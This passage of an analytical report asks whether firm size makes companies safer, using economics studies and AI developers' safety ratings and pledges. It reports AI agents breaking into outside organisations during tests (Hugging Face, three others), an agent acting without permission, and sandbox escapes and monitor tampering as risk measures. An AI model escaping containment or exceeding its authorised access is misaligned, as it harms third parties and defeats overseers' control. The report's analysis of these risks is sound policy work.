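Compulsory insurance can partly make up for a firm's lack of assets. The firm pays a premium that reflects the expected harm, and if the insurer can observe how careful the firm is and adjusts the premium accordingly, the firm has the right incentive. If the insurer can't observe this, insurance weakens the firm's incentive to be careful. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) imagines a nuclear operator worth $200 million with a compulsory $1 billion policy. It may skimp on training its staff, because the insurer can't tell and the operator no longer stands to lose its own money. Shavell also notes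 that requiring firms to own a minimum amount of assets can exclude small firms whose activity is worth the risk.

Neither insurance nor a minimum-assets rule could cover a catastrophe that caused $100 trillion in damage. By comparison, American law required nuclear plants to maintain about $660 million of cover in 1987, according to Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*. Large firms can also put a dangerous activity into a subsidiary with few assets. The parent's wealth then adds nothing to the subsidiary's caution unless courts can reach that wealth.

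### Future profits and the expectation of rescue

A firm that fails also loses the profit it would have made later. Suppose an AI developer can save $50 million by skipping a set of tests, but doing so adds a 0.1 percent chance of an accident that destroys the company. If its future profits are worth $100 billion, skipping the tests costs it $100 million on average, so it runs them. A struggling rival with future profits worth $10 billion would lose only $10 million on average, so it skips them.

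Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tried to explain why American deposit insurance worked well for most of its first 50 years and ran into major problems only in the early 1980s. The government insured deposits at a flat rate, which gave banks a reason to gamble because somebody else would cover the losses. Keeley's hypothesis was that banks had been careful because they didn't want to lose their charters, or licences to operate, which were very valuable while the law restricted competition. As competition increased, charters lost value, and banks took on riskier assets and held less capital to absorb losses.

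To test this, Keeley used data on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. Banks with a higher market value relative to their assets held more capital and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests their lenders also thought them safer. Later studies of charter value and risk have had mixed results. All the banks in Keeley's sample were large, so his evidence is about market power and expected profit, and is little help in judging whether large banks are safer than small ones.

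Size may even make a firm less cautious, because governments are more likely to rescue large firms. If the developer with $100 billion of future profits thinks there is a 75% chance that the government would rescue it, its expected loss from skipping the tests falls to $25 million, so it skips them. A company that supplies AI to the army and half the civil service might reasonably expect a rescue. The government couldn't rescue a firm after a catastrophe that destroyed them both, but expecting a rescue could still make the firm careless about the smaller accidents that come before such a catastrophe.

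### Economies of scale and divided responsibility

Some safety measures cost the same however much a firm sells. A test laboratory that costs $20 million a year and prevents $1 of damage per unit is worthwhile for a firm that sells 30 million units a year, but not for one that sells 3 million. A large firm can also employ specialists whom a small firm would need only a few weeks a year.

Economies of scale make safety cheaper for large firms, but this does not guarantee that they will spend money on it, because growth also divides responsibility among more people. In a small firm, the engineer who finds a fault may talk to the owner that afternoon. In a large one, she may have to persuade several managers responsible for the schedule, and each of them can believe that another department has checked the problem. Shareholders then bear the cost of an accident, and most of them will never hear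 about the fault.

Market power doesn't guarantee safety spending either. A firm with few competitors can raise its prices to pay for safety without losing many customers, but its investors can demand the extra money as profit instead. How much the firm spends on safety depends on who controls the money and what they want.

### When cutting corners wins the race

A careless firm often loses customers in an ordinary market, but carelessness can help it win a race to invent something. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. *AI race*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the model fits any technology whose first developer gets most of the benefit and can save time by relaxing precautions.

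Each team has a capability level c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins without one. The number e measures enmity, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second team has to choose a level just below s − Δ, so its expected payoff from winning is about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e) × s. It therefore overtakes whenever s is greater than Δ/e, and the most safety the leader can afford is:

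s = Δ/e, or 1 if the lead is larger than e

With a lead of 0.3 and maximum enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If enmity is only 0.5, the leader can double its safety level, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent.

More teams make the race more dangerous because the leader's nearest rival is usually closer. If capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, the average lead is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. At maximum enmity, that raises the average chance of disaster from 67 to 83 percent. The abstract of *Racing to the precipice* adds that these dangers are greatest when risk-taking matters more than skill. It also reports, as a surprising result, that the danger grows as teams know more about each other. A leader that doesn't know how close its rivals are cannot cut safety by exactly the amount needed to stay ahead.

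The leader's own size doesn't appear in the formula, so two enormous companies with nearly equal AI systems would be as reckless as two small ones. Fewer competitors, a longer lead or less hostility would make the leader safer, so mergers between developers might help, but only by removing a rival. The model assumes that safety work always slows a developer down and that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Competition may have a different effect in industries where accidents slow a firm down.

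### Profits and airline accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested whether more profitable airlines have fewer accidents. She compared the accidents of 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 with each airline's operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue) in the previous year. She used the previous year's margin because an accident can reduce profit in the year it happens. She also adjusted for the number and length of flights, experience, foreign routes, Alaska's harsh conditions and general changes from year to year.

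An increase of 7.6 percentage points (one standard deviation) in an airline's profit margin was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The estimate is fairly imprecise and just misses the usual standard of statistical significance. But the relationship became stronger and clearer when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, which counts against the possibility that good managers produce both high profits and few accidents. Rose also cites research by Evans on 105 airlines between 1970 and 1987 that produced a nearly identical estimate.

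The effect came mainly from the smaller airlines in the sample. Among them, the same increase in margin was associated with roughly 16 to 21 percent fewer accidents, while Rose found no clear effect among the largest airlines. There were too few accidents to establish a difference between the groups. Less serious incidents were far more common, and for these the groups clearly differed. An extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents at small airlines, but slightly more at large ones. Incident reports are less reliable than accident records, though, because a careful airline may report more of what goes wrong.

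Rose suggests that the largest airlines may find it easier to borrow, or that the FAA may watch them more closely. Either would keep their safety spending steady when profits fall. This steadiness is an advantage of large, regulated firms, but it doesn't show that they are safer on average.

In a later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, Madsen, of Brigham Young University, found that airlines were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU. The likelihood of an accident fell by 7 percent for every 10 percent by which an airline missed or exceeded its profit goal. Rose's equation could not have shown this pattern, because it allowed accidents only to rise or only to fall as profits grew. One plausible explanation is that an airline close to its target can still reach it by cutting maintenance or training, while an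 airline far above its target doesn't need those cuts and one far below would miss it even with them. If AI developers behave similarly, the risk is greatest shortly before a release date or revenue target that they can only just meet.

### Debt, cash and workplace injuries

Airline accidents are rare, so researchers who want more data often study workplace injuries. American workplaces have more than 3.5 million injuries and illnesses a year, according to the insurance magazine Carrier Management (2016). In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) used the government's annual injury survey to examine whether firms cut safety when short of money.

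Cohn and Wardlaw found that injury rates rise with a firm's debt. Rates also rise after a sudden loss of cash and fall after a sudden gain, and this effect was strongest in firms with more debt. *The Effect of Firm Finances on Workplace Safety* (2013), an earlier draft of their paper, describes how they compared each workplace with itself over time and looked for changes in cash flow that had little to do with the workplace. These precautions make it more likely that lack of money caused the injuries, rather than, say, incompetent management causing both the debt and the injuries.

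Cohn and Wardlaw also found that firms with more injuries were worth substantially less. Their owners therefore had a financial reason to prevent injuries, but some firms apparently failed to because they lacked the cash or needed it for something more urgent. This differs from Shavell's problem, in which a judgment-proof firm underinvests in safety because it won't bear the cost of an accident. A firm that is short of cash may underinvest even though it will bear that cost.

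Lenders can make this worse. Loan contracts often require a firm to keep its debt or profits within certain limits, and if it doesn't, the lender can demand changes. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that the resulting pressure to cut costs harmed the safety of ordinary employees. It also cites earlier research on financial reporting pressure, which found that injuries tend to increase at firms that meet or just beat analysts' profit forecasts. This fits Madsen's finding about airlines. But injury rates have fallen after private equity firms bought companies, possibly because managers no longer had to satisfy the stock market every quarter.

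*Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, which covers American metal mining, is probably the most useful study for thinking about an AI boom. When the price of a metal rises, a mine has more money for safety, but each hour it spends on safety also costs it more in lost production. No single mine controls world metal prices, so changes in them come close to a natural experiment. Higher prices substantially increased both injuries and violations of safety rules. But changes that gave mines more cash without making production more valuable reduced injuries.

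Having more money helps safety, but an opportunity to earn much more by working faster can more than cancel the benefit. Frontier AI developers have had both the money and the opportunity. Anthropic described the effect of that opportunity when it admitted that safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors. A grant reserved for safety research would resemble the extra cash in the mining study, whereas a surge in demand for AI models resembles the rise in metal prices.

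### Competition and nuclear safety

Rose found no increase in accident risk after the US removed most economic controls on airlines in 1978. Nuclear power offers a cleaner comparison because only some plants changed owners. Starting in the late 1990s, utilities with regulated prices sold about half of America's commercial reactors to independent companies that had to sell electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the buyers would neglect safety to increase profits.

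Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at the reactors that utilities sold with the change over the same period at those they kept. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affected all reactors. She looked at fires, serious enforcement actions, workers' radiation exposure and unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction. The sold reactors became safer relative to the others, and they also generated much more electricity.

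Hausman's explanation is that safe plants are also profitable. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $30 above its running costs on each megawatt-hour, each idle day costs the owner $720,000. Under the old system, regulators set prices to cover costs, so a utility had much less to lose from an outage. Market prices gave the new owners a stronger reason to maintain their equipment. She stresses that this depends on a regulator with the power to shut down unsafe plants.

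The improvement may not be real. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of the power changes after correcting what they considered errors in the data and method. The effect became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009 or looked only at earlier years. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, replied to their criticisms. Even Lei and Tsai's results show no sign of the deterioration that policymakers had feared.

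Competition thus seems to have done little harm to routine safety in airlines and nuclear power, while Keeley blamed it for greater risk-taking in banks. The difference may lie in how soon carelessness costs a firm money. A neglected reactor stops producing power, but a risky loan can look like a good one for years. AI developers face both immediate and delayed consequences. Poor containment slowed OpenAI down because it had to pause training after the Hugging Face break-in. But a model that behaved well in every test while having goals its developer didn't intend would do its developer no harm until it acted on those goals.

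### Is size itself an advantage?

The evidence on size alone is thin. After adjusting for profit margins and operating conditions, Rose found no statistically significant difference in accident rates among small, medium and large airlines. Even her "small" airlines were fairly large for the industry, because she had to leave out nearly all regional carriers and every commuter airline.

In one dataset, experience, which tends to come with size, was more strongly linked to safety. An airline with 2.5 billion more miles of flying experience reported 63 percent fewer incidents. The effect on total accidents was small and uncertain. The effect on fatal accidents was larger, but that estimate deserves caution because they were so rare, at about one per airline every six years.

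Workplace statistics also show no simple relationship between size and safety. In the government's injury survey, mid-sized workplaces have usually reported more injuries per worker than either very small or very large ones. Deaths per worker, however, are generally higher in small workplaces, and deaths are much harder to leave out of the records than injuries like a sprained back. Small employers are therefore probably less safe than their injury reports suggest. Some of the difference comes from the type of work, since small employers do a lot of construction and farming. These figures are only weak evidence about firm size, because a small workplace may belong to a very large company.

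A firm with a low accident rate can still have many accidents. If a large airline has half the accident rate of a small one but flies ten times as often, it has five times as many accidents. The same applies to an AI developer whose model is twice as reliable as a competitor's but has a hundred times as many users.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing was one of the world's largest manufacturers, highly profitable and closely regulated, when two of its new 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people. In both, an angle-of-attack sensor, which supplies the measurement for the stall warnings described earlier, gave a faulty reading. The reading activated MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Each aircraft had two of these sensors, but Boeing had designed MCAS to rely on only one at a time.

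Boeing had revenue of about $101 billion in 2018 and could easily pay the victims' families, so limited assets do not explain the failure. It also had valuable future business to protect. American regulators grounded the MAX for about 20 months, and Boeing lost roughly $20 billion, vastly more than a better design would have cost. A firm that weighed the risk correctly would have used both sensors.

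Competition probably contributed, even though Boeing had only one serious rival for aircraft of this kind. That rival, Airbus, had already begun selling a more efficient version of its own airliner. Boeing chose to update the 737, a design from the 1960s, partly because that was faster than developing a new aircraft. It also wanted airlines to be able to use the MAX without retraining pilots in simulators, and promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if regulators required such training. This gave Boeing a reason to present MCAS as a minor change.

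Divided responsibility also contributed to the crashes. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, but some of the people who assessed its safety, including some at the FAA, relied on an earlier description. The FAA had also delegated much of the approval work to Boeing's own employees. A US House committee that investigated the crashes blamed mistaken engineering assumptions, a lack of openness by Boeing's management and inadequate oversight by the FAA.

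Boeing's failure with the 737 MAX does not show that large manufacturers are usually careless, because it is one case, chosen because the company failed. Commercial flying is very safe, Boeing built a large share of the aircraft, and no small firm makes similar ones for comparison. The case does show that a large, profitable, regulated firm can still make a serious safety mistake. Scale also made the mistake more dangerous, because Boeing put the same software into every MAX it delivered. An AI developer with one widely used model could likewise repeat a single mistake in millions of places at once.

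### Routine accidents and rare catastrophes

Nearly all of this evidence concerns fairly common events such as injuries, fires and emergency shutdowns. Firms experience them often enough to learn what they cost, and researchers can count them. Hausman points out that the most important nuclear risk, a catastrophic accident, can't be measured directly. She assumes that plants with fewer small failures also have a lower risk of disaster, which is reasonable but unproven.

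Direct evidence on disasters would take a very long time to collect. Suppose that the sale of 50 reactors had doubled each one's yearly chance of a severe accident from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000. The probability of seeing no severe accidents over ten years would have fallen only from about 95 to 90 percent. Because the most likely record in either case would show no severe accidents, a study of that record could easily miss a doubling of the risk.

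Incentives also change with the size of the harm. A nuclear operator pays the whole cost of a week's outage, so profit gives it a good reason to prevent one. It would pay only part of the cost of a meltdown near a city, so Hausman accepts that the private incentive to prevent such accidents is inadequate. She also warns that an owner about to close a plant may stop making repairs, since it has no future profits to protect. An AI developer close to bankruptcy would be in a similar position, except that it might see one last, risky model as a way to survive.

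Routine safety is a better guide to catastrophic risk when the two have the same causes. Poor maintenance can cause both minor engine faults and fatal crashes, so an airline that prevents the faults probably helps prevent crashes too. But an AI developer with excellent filters against offensive answers may have learned little about containing an agent that tries to escape. Escapes from test environments and undetected tampering with monitors are closer to the failures that could cause a catastrophe, so comparing developers of different sizes on these would be more informative than counting complaints about their products.

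## How AI developers of different sizes compare on safety

No regulator publishes accident rates for AI developers as American regulators do for airlines. The closest substitutes are ratings by outside groups, which rely mainly on what the companies choose to publish. The broadest, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), grades nine developers. The smallest companies score poorly, but Anthropic and OpenAI, which are smaller than Google and Meta, have the two highest scores.

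The nine developers fall roughly into three groups. Google, Meta and Alibaba are large firms that earn most of their money from other businesses, such as advertising and online shopping. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI specialise in frontier models. Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai are smaller and release open-weight models. The groups overlap, since xAI now belongs to SpaceX, and some large firms, including Alibaba and the phone maker Xiaomi, also release open-weight models.

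### How the ratings work

The index has 37 indicators in six areas: testing for dangerous abilities, harm from current products, safety frameworks, plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, governance, and openness. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades on a scale where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

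The main weakness is that the experts could grade only what they could see. The institute says it has to assume official reports are true and has difficulty telling poor disclosure from poor practice. For instance, it can't assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights from theft, because they rarely disclose it. The scores also don't certify that any particular model is safe in use, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

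The institute also campaigns for limits on AI, as it did with the 2023 open letter. Companies can earn credit in its index for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be controlled, and for answering the institute's own survey. Both indicators belong to the openness area, but they didn't decide the top places, since averaging the published grades for the other five areas leaves the top four companies in the same order.

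A second rating, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers only openness. It scores 13 companies out of 100 on how much they reveal about building, testing and distributing their main model. IBM came first with 95. The next two, Writer and AI21 Labs, are small companies that sell to businesses, and both scored much higher than Google or Meta. xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14. Companies that prepared their own reports for the researchers scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures the effort put into reporting. A company could also score well by revealing a great deal about an unsafe model.

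*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by the non-profit SaferAI, scores twelve developers' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. This is a good way to compare what companies promise, but a company can do less or more than it promises.

### What outsiders can observe

The table combines the two indexes. The testing grade covers tests by the company and by outsiders. The transparency column shows which of three groups Wan and colleagues put each company in. The average score was 78 in the top group, 36 in the middle and 15 at the bottom. The other columns use the Future of Life Institute's data.

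| Developer | Type | Overall grade | Testing | Transparency | Safety papers, 2023 to May 2026 | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Large, diversified | C (2.01) | C+ | Middle | 40 | Yes |
| Meta | Large, diversified | D+ (1.32) | D+ | Middle | 9 | Yes |
| Alibaba | Large, diversified | D- (0.87) | F | Middle | 4 | No |
| Anthropic | Specialist | C+ (2.66) | C+ | Middle | 46 | Yes |
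| OpenAI | Specialist | C (2.28) | C+ | Middle | 28 | Yes |
| xAI | Specialist | F (0.65) | D- | Bottom | 0 | Yes |
| Z.ai | Smaller | D- (0.88) | F | Not scored | 0 | No |
| DeepSeek | Smaller | F (0.47) | F | Middle | 0 | No |
| Mistral | Smaller | F (0.33) | F | Bottom | 0 | No |

Smaller developers have the lowest average overall score, at 0.56, compared with 1.40 for the large firms and 1.86 for the specialists. But the gap between Anthropic and xAI, both specialists, is wider than the gap between any two group averages, and among the large firms, Google scores more than twice as high as Alibaba.

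The two indexes sometimes give different results. DeepSeek is in the same transparency group as Google but fails the safety index. Meta's transparency score fell by 29 points between 2024 and 2025, but it then rose from sixth to fourth place in the safety index.

Neither index covers Microsoft or Xiaomi, but *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 AI agents, includes Microsoft. It found the most consistent safety reporting at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety categories, while those from Manus and Moonshot AI each had information in one. Yet the eight agents with known incidents or reported security concerns included Claude Code and products from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Good reporting doesn't prevent incidents, though researchers also look harder for faults in popular products.

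The paper count covers research relevant to extreme risks, such as interpretability and tests for dangerous abilities. It weights minor and major papers equally and leaves out unpublished work. Even so, the differences between companies are large and don't follow company size. Google's parent company is many times larger than Anthropic but published slightly less of this research, and Meta published far less.

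Anthropic hasn't published safety research faster as it has grown. It published 20 safety papers in 2025 and 8 in the first five months of 2026, about the same rate. According to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, the company's revenue grew by 1,300 percent in a year. Anthropic may have expanded its unpublished safety work, but other developers can't learn from that.

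Figures on safety staff and spending are scarce. The Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", and those people work on immediate product safety. Zvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. In November it was moving more than 100 people to safety projects, or about 2 percent of its staff.

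Google DeepMind's fund for outside safety research pays out $5 million to $15 million a year, and OpenAI has committed $7.5 million to a fund set up by the UK's AI Security Institute. In March the OpenAI Foundation, the company's non-profit arm, promised to invest at least $1 billion within a year, with "AI resilience" as a core focus, though the money also covers other causes. None of these figures measures how much computing power a company gives its own safety researchers, a factor that made a large difference in Gan's model.

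The experts rated OpenAI's arrangements for outside testing best. OpenAI gave testers a version of its model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and let some of them publish their findings after a review. But it told the institute that outside tests finished only after staff throughout the company had been using the model for some time, so the tests would have come too late if the model had been dangerous inside the company. One expert criticised Anthropic for its "minimal external footprint", though this criticism applies less since METR employees started working there in the autumn.

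Non-profits are not in the table because they mostly study and test other people's models. Their good safety record doesn't show that a non-profit would build frontier models more carefully. OpenAI began as a non-profit, but it became a far larger company at the same time as it changed its structure, which makes it hard to tell how each change affected its safety.

### The incidents of 2026

The institute stopped collecting evidence before the summer's incidents came to light, and those incidents involved the two companies it scored highest. On 16 July, Hugging Face reported the break-in to its systems, several days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. Anthropic then searched its records and disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, going back to April. In September it disclosed a fourth incident.

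This suggests that both companies took too little care, especially in noticing what their own models were doing. Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did, and some of Anthropic's break-ins went undisclosed for about three months. However, Anthropic searched for incidents that nobody had accused it of, and it could have kept quiet about them. It also mentioned the break-ins to investors, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

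The problem also arose earlier at Alibaba, a Chinese company much larger than the American specialists, when an agent acted without permission. The Future of Life Institute's experts thought Alibaba had dealt with the incident properly.

Counting incidents is a bad way to rank developers, because the count depends on how many risky tests a company runs and how well it monitors them. Suppose one company runs 10,000 tests, its agents escape in one test out of 2,000, and it detects and reports every escape. It will report about five escapes. A second company runs 1,000 tests and its agents escape in one out of 200, but it notices only a fifth of the escapes, so it will report about one. The second company will look five times as safe even though its agents escape ten times as often per test. A developer whose agents are too weak to escape will look safer still, because it will have no escapes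 to report.

In a fairer comparison, one outside team would test every developer's sandboxes with the same agent and record how often it escaped and how long the developer's staff took to notice. A small developer with a simple, well-isolated system might do better than a large one with thousands of machines to configure.

The comparison is different again for product harms. The institute's experts cited a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety, lawsuits that blame OpenAI's chatbot for deaths, and reports that xAI's model had produced sexualised images of real people, including minors. Meta is by far the largest and most profitable of these companies, and its size evidently didn't prevent serious failures. However, such cases are weak evidence about whether it could contain an agent that tried to escape.

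### What happened to the promises to pause

A promise to stop when a model becomes too dangerous is a useful test of a company's priorities, because a company that keeps it could lose its market position. In its first safety framework, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its ability to build stronger models outran its ability to follow its own safety procedures.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed it. The company argued that the risk of catastrophe depends on what several developers do, and that strict measures taken by one developer regardless of what the others do could be counterproductive. It now promises to delay development if necessary, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. This is close to how the leader behaves in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, where it can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows.

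Anthropic's argument is serious, and it resembles Alexander's warning about pauses that only the careful companies obey. But the argument is also very convenient for a company growing so quickly, and outsiders cannot tell how much it mattered compared with commercial interest.

Other developers had already loosened their promises. In its first framework, Google DeepMind said it "would" put development on hold in certain conditions. In the second, it said its response "may" include doing so, and in the third it dropped the commitment. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists that third version alongside Anthropic's old framework, so Google dropped its promise before Anthropic did. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In its latest framework, Meta replaced an instruction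 to stop at the highest level of danger with "Develop with Mitigations".

Google and Meta retreated from their promises even though their enormous advertising income would let them survive a long delay in AI far more easily than OpenAI or Anthropic. This suggests that fear of losing the race mattered more than the ability to afford a pause.

xAI may have made the strongest remaining written promise, saying in 2025 that it would "fully shut down the relevant system" if necessary. But the institute's experts found no procedure connecting xAI's danger thresholds to its decisions, and called those thresholds "effectively non-binding". A written promise is therefore weak evidence of how a company will act. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), this voluntary system began to weaken before governments had put anything lasting in its place.

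### When caution costs money

Anthropic has sometimes given up a competitive advantage for the sake of caution. It delayed the public release of Mythos because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own, including in nearly every major operating system. Amodei says the delay lost Anthropic part of its lead. That is a real sacrifice, although a release that led to a wave of cyberattacks could also have been very expensive for Anthropic. The delay also did not fully contain the model. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

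The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved a release, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests. After the Hugging Face break-in, another escape would have been especially embarrassing. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since a model that exceeds its limits is hard to sell to businesses. A month after the report, Zvi was expecting a version 6.2, which suggests that OpenAI skipped a version rather than abandoning the line.

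In both cases the danger was visible and likely to cost the developer money soon. We can't infer much from either decision about how the company would handle a popular model that only its own safety researchers suspected was dangerous.

The documents for Anthropic's share offering in October are more informative about money than most company statements because a false statement in them can have legal consequences. Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could reduce its revenue and slow its progress. It also said it might discover dangerous abilities only after releasing a model, and then have to withdraw or retrain it "at significant expense". Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* describes a further warning that models might develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place.

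In such documents, companies list every risk they can think of, so these warnings don't show how much Anthropic expects to spend on safety. Zvi thinks Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company and played down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. He also reports that its business plan relies on using AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. A long slowdown would therefore conflict with the plan it gave its shareholders.

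Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, but it has agreed to pay hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power over the coming years. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that many of these costs are fixed while revenue depends on how much customers use the models, so slower growth could leave the company short of money. In the studies of workplace injuries, debt and targets that firms could only just meet seemed to make them less careful, and Anthropic now has something like both.

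Shareholders may add to the pressure. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicts that if OpenAI releases a stronger model, analysts could call Anthropic too slow and too safe. So far there is little sign of this. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its six-week training delay, but Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway.

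### The race to the top

Amodei uses Anthropic's recruiting to illustrate the race to the top, in which competitors copy a careful company's practices. When candidates join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He believes customers and the press can have a similar effect. The leading company has the most influence, but others have some too.

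Safety frameworks are the best example in his favour. METR proposed the idea in 2023, Anthropic adopted the first one that September, and METR later counted twelve, from large companies such as Microsoft and Amazon as well as small ones such as Magic, which builds coding models. However, governments deserve some of the credit. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading companies promised to develop such frameworks, and some may have been keeping that promise rather than copying Anthropic.

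Amodei also thinks safety helps a company sell, because businesses want models they can understand and control, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Wan and colleagues' results partly fit this view, since companies that sell mainly to businesses were considerably more open than the rest. But business customers may care more about privacy, reliability and legal risk than about catastrophes that would mostly harm other people.

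The history of the pause promises is harder to reconcile with a race to the top. Anthropic kept the stricter promise while OpenAI and Google loosened theirs, then loosened its own. One of the institute's experts thought this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Judging by the dates, Anthropic isn't to blame for the whole decline, but it seems to have followed its competitors on this point.

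Promises that depend on competitors also give no company a reason to go first. If four companies each agree to be strict only if the others are, one careless company can release the rest from their promises. In June, Tech Trenches called Anthropic's conditional offer to slow down "a pledge that never has to be kept". Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is a better example because it applies whatever competitors do.

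Some critics doubt that Anthropic is careful enough to set an example. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that fundraising and competition drive the company's decisions more than its formal safety rules do. It also claims that Anthropic put secret non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and dropped them only after people criticised OpenAI for a similar practice. If so, a scandal at a competitor improved Anthropic's conduct, which is a different mechanism from the one Amodei describes.

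Amodei concedes that leading the field also speeds it up, and the Future of Life Institute says Anthropic has arguably become the main driver of the race to superintelligence. Nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic, but researchers could test whether it has influenced other developers' safety practices. They could record who adopted each of the main practices and when, and check whether the others followed Anthropic's example or responded to a new law or a public incident.

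### Whether size explains the differences

Size probably explains some of the lowest grades. Testing a model for many kinds of danger takes specialists and money, and small developers have less revenue. But Alibaba hasn't published a safety framework despite having plenty of money, and Magic, a tiny company, has published one. Meta can afford more safety research than it publishes.

The grades correspond more closely to how near a developer is to the frontier than to its size. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the strongest models and got the highest scores. This is partly because the index's experts apply the same standards to every company. A developer whose model can't yet help anyone build a weapon may reasonably run fewer tests for that danger, but it will get a lower grade. Such a developer can still become dangerous quickly if its models improve before its safety work does.

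The companies' founding purposes fit the results about equally well. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all took the dangers of advanced AI seriously, and DeepMind seems to have kept some of that concern within Google. Neither explanation fits xAI well. It has competed near the frontier, and its founder, Elon Musk, had warned about AI for years, yet it received a failing grade on the index.

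xAI's ranking also changed too quickly for size or purpose to explain. It was fourth in December 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, and seventh by July. Some of the fall may reflect silence rather than conduct, because xAI failed to answer the institute's survey for the first time.

Governance has had less visible effect than its designers presumably hoped. An independent trust elects most of Anthropic's board, but according to Zvi, the founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters and can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The trust did not prevent the company from dropping its pledge to pause, though the trustees may have agreed with the change. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. The institute's experts couldn't establish which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' consent.

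Nine companies are too few to separate these explanations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took the top three places, and they share several traits, including strong models, safety-minded founders and years of published safety research. The chance that three particular companies would take the top three places by luck is 1 in 84, but that figure is the same for every trait they share, and such traits are easy to pick out after seeing the grades. A company with safety-minded founders and much weaker models would help distinguish purpose from closeness to the frontier, but none of the nine fits that description.

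## Whether regulation makes large developers safer or shields them from competition

The companies with the best safety ratings were already testing their models and publishing safety frameworks before any law required it. Several governments now require some of this work from large developers. Such laws could make AI safer by changing how those developers behave. They could also change which developers survive, since a start-up may not be able to afford to comply with a rule that a large company can easily afford. A law can easily have one of these effects without the other, but people who argue about regulation often treat them as the same.

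### Which developers the laws cover

A coverage threshold is the revenue, compute or capability level above which a law applies to a developer. The table compares California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task.

| Law | Who has some duties | Who has the full duties | Start | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations | Those with annual revenue above $500 million | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
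| RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
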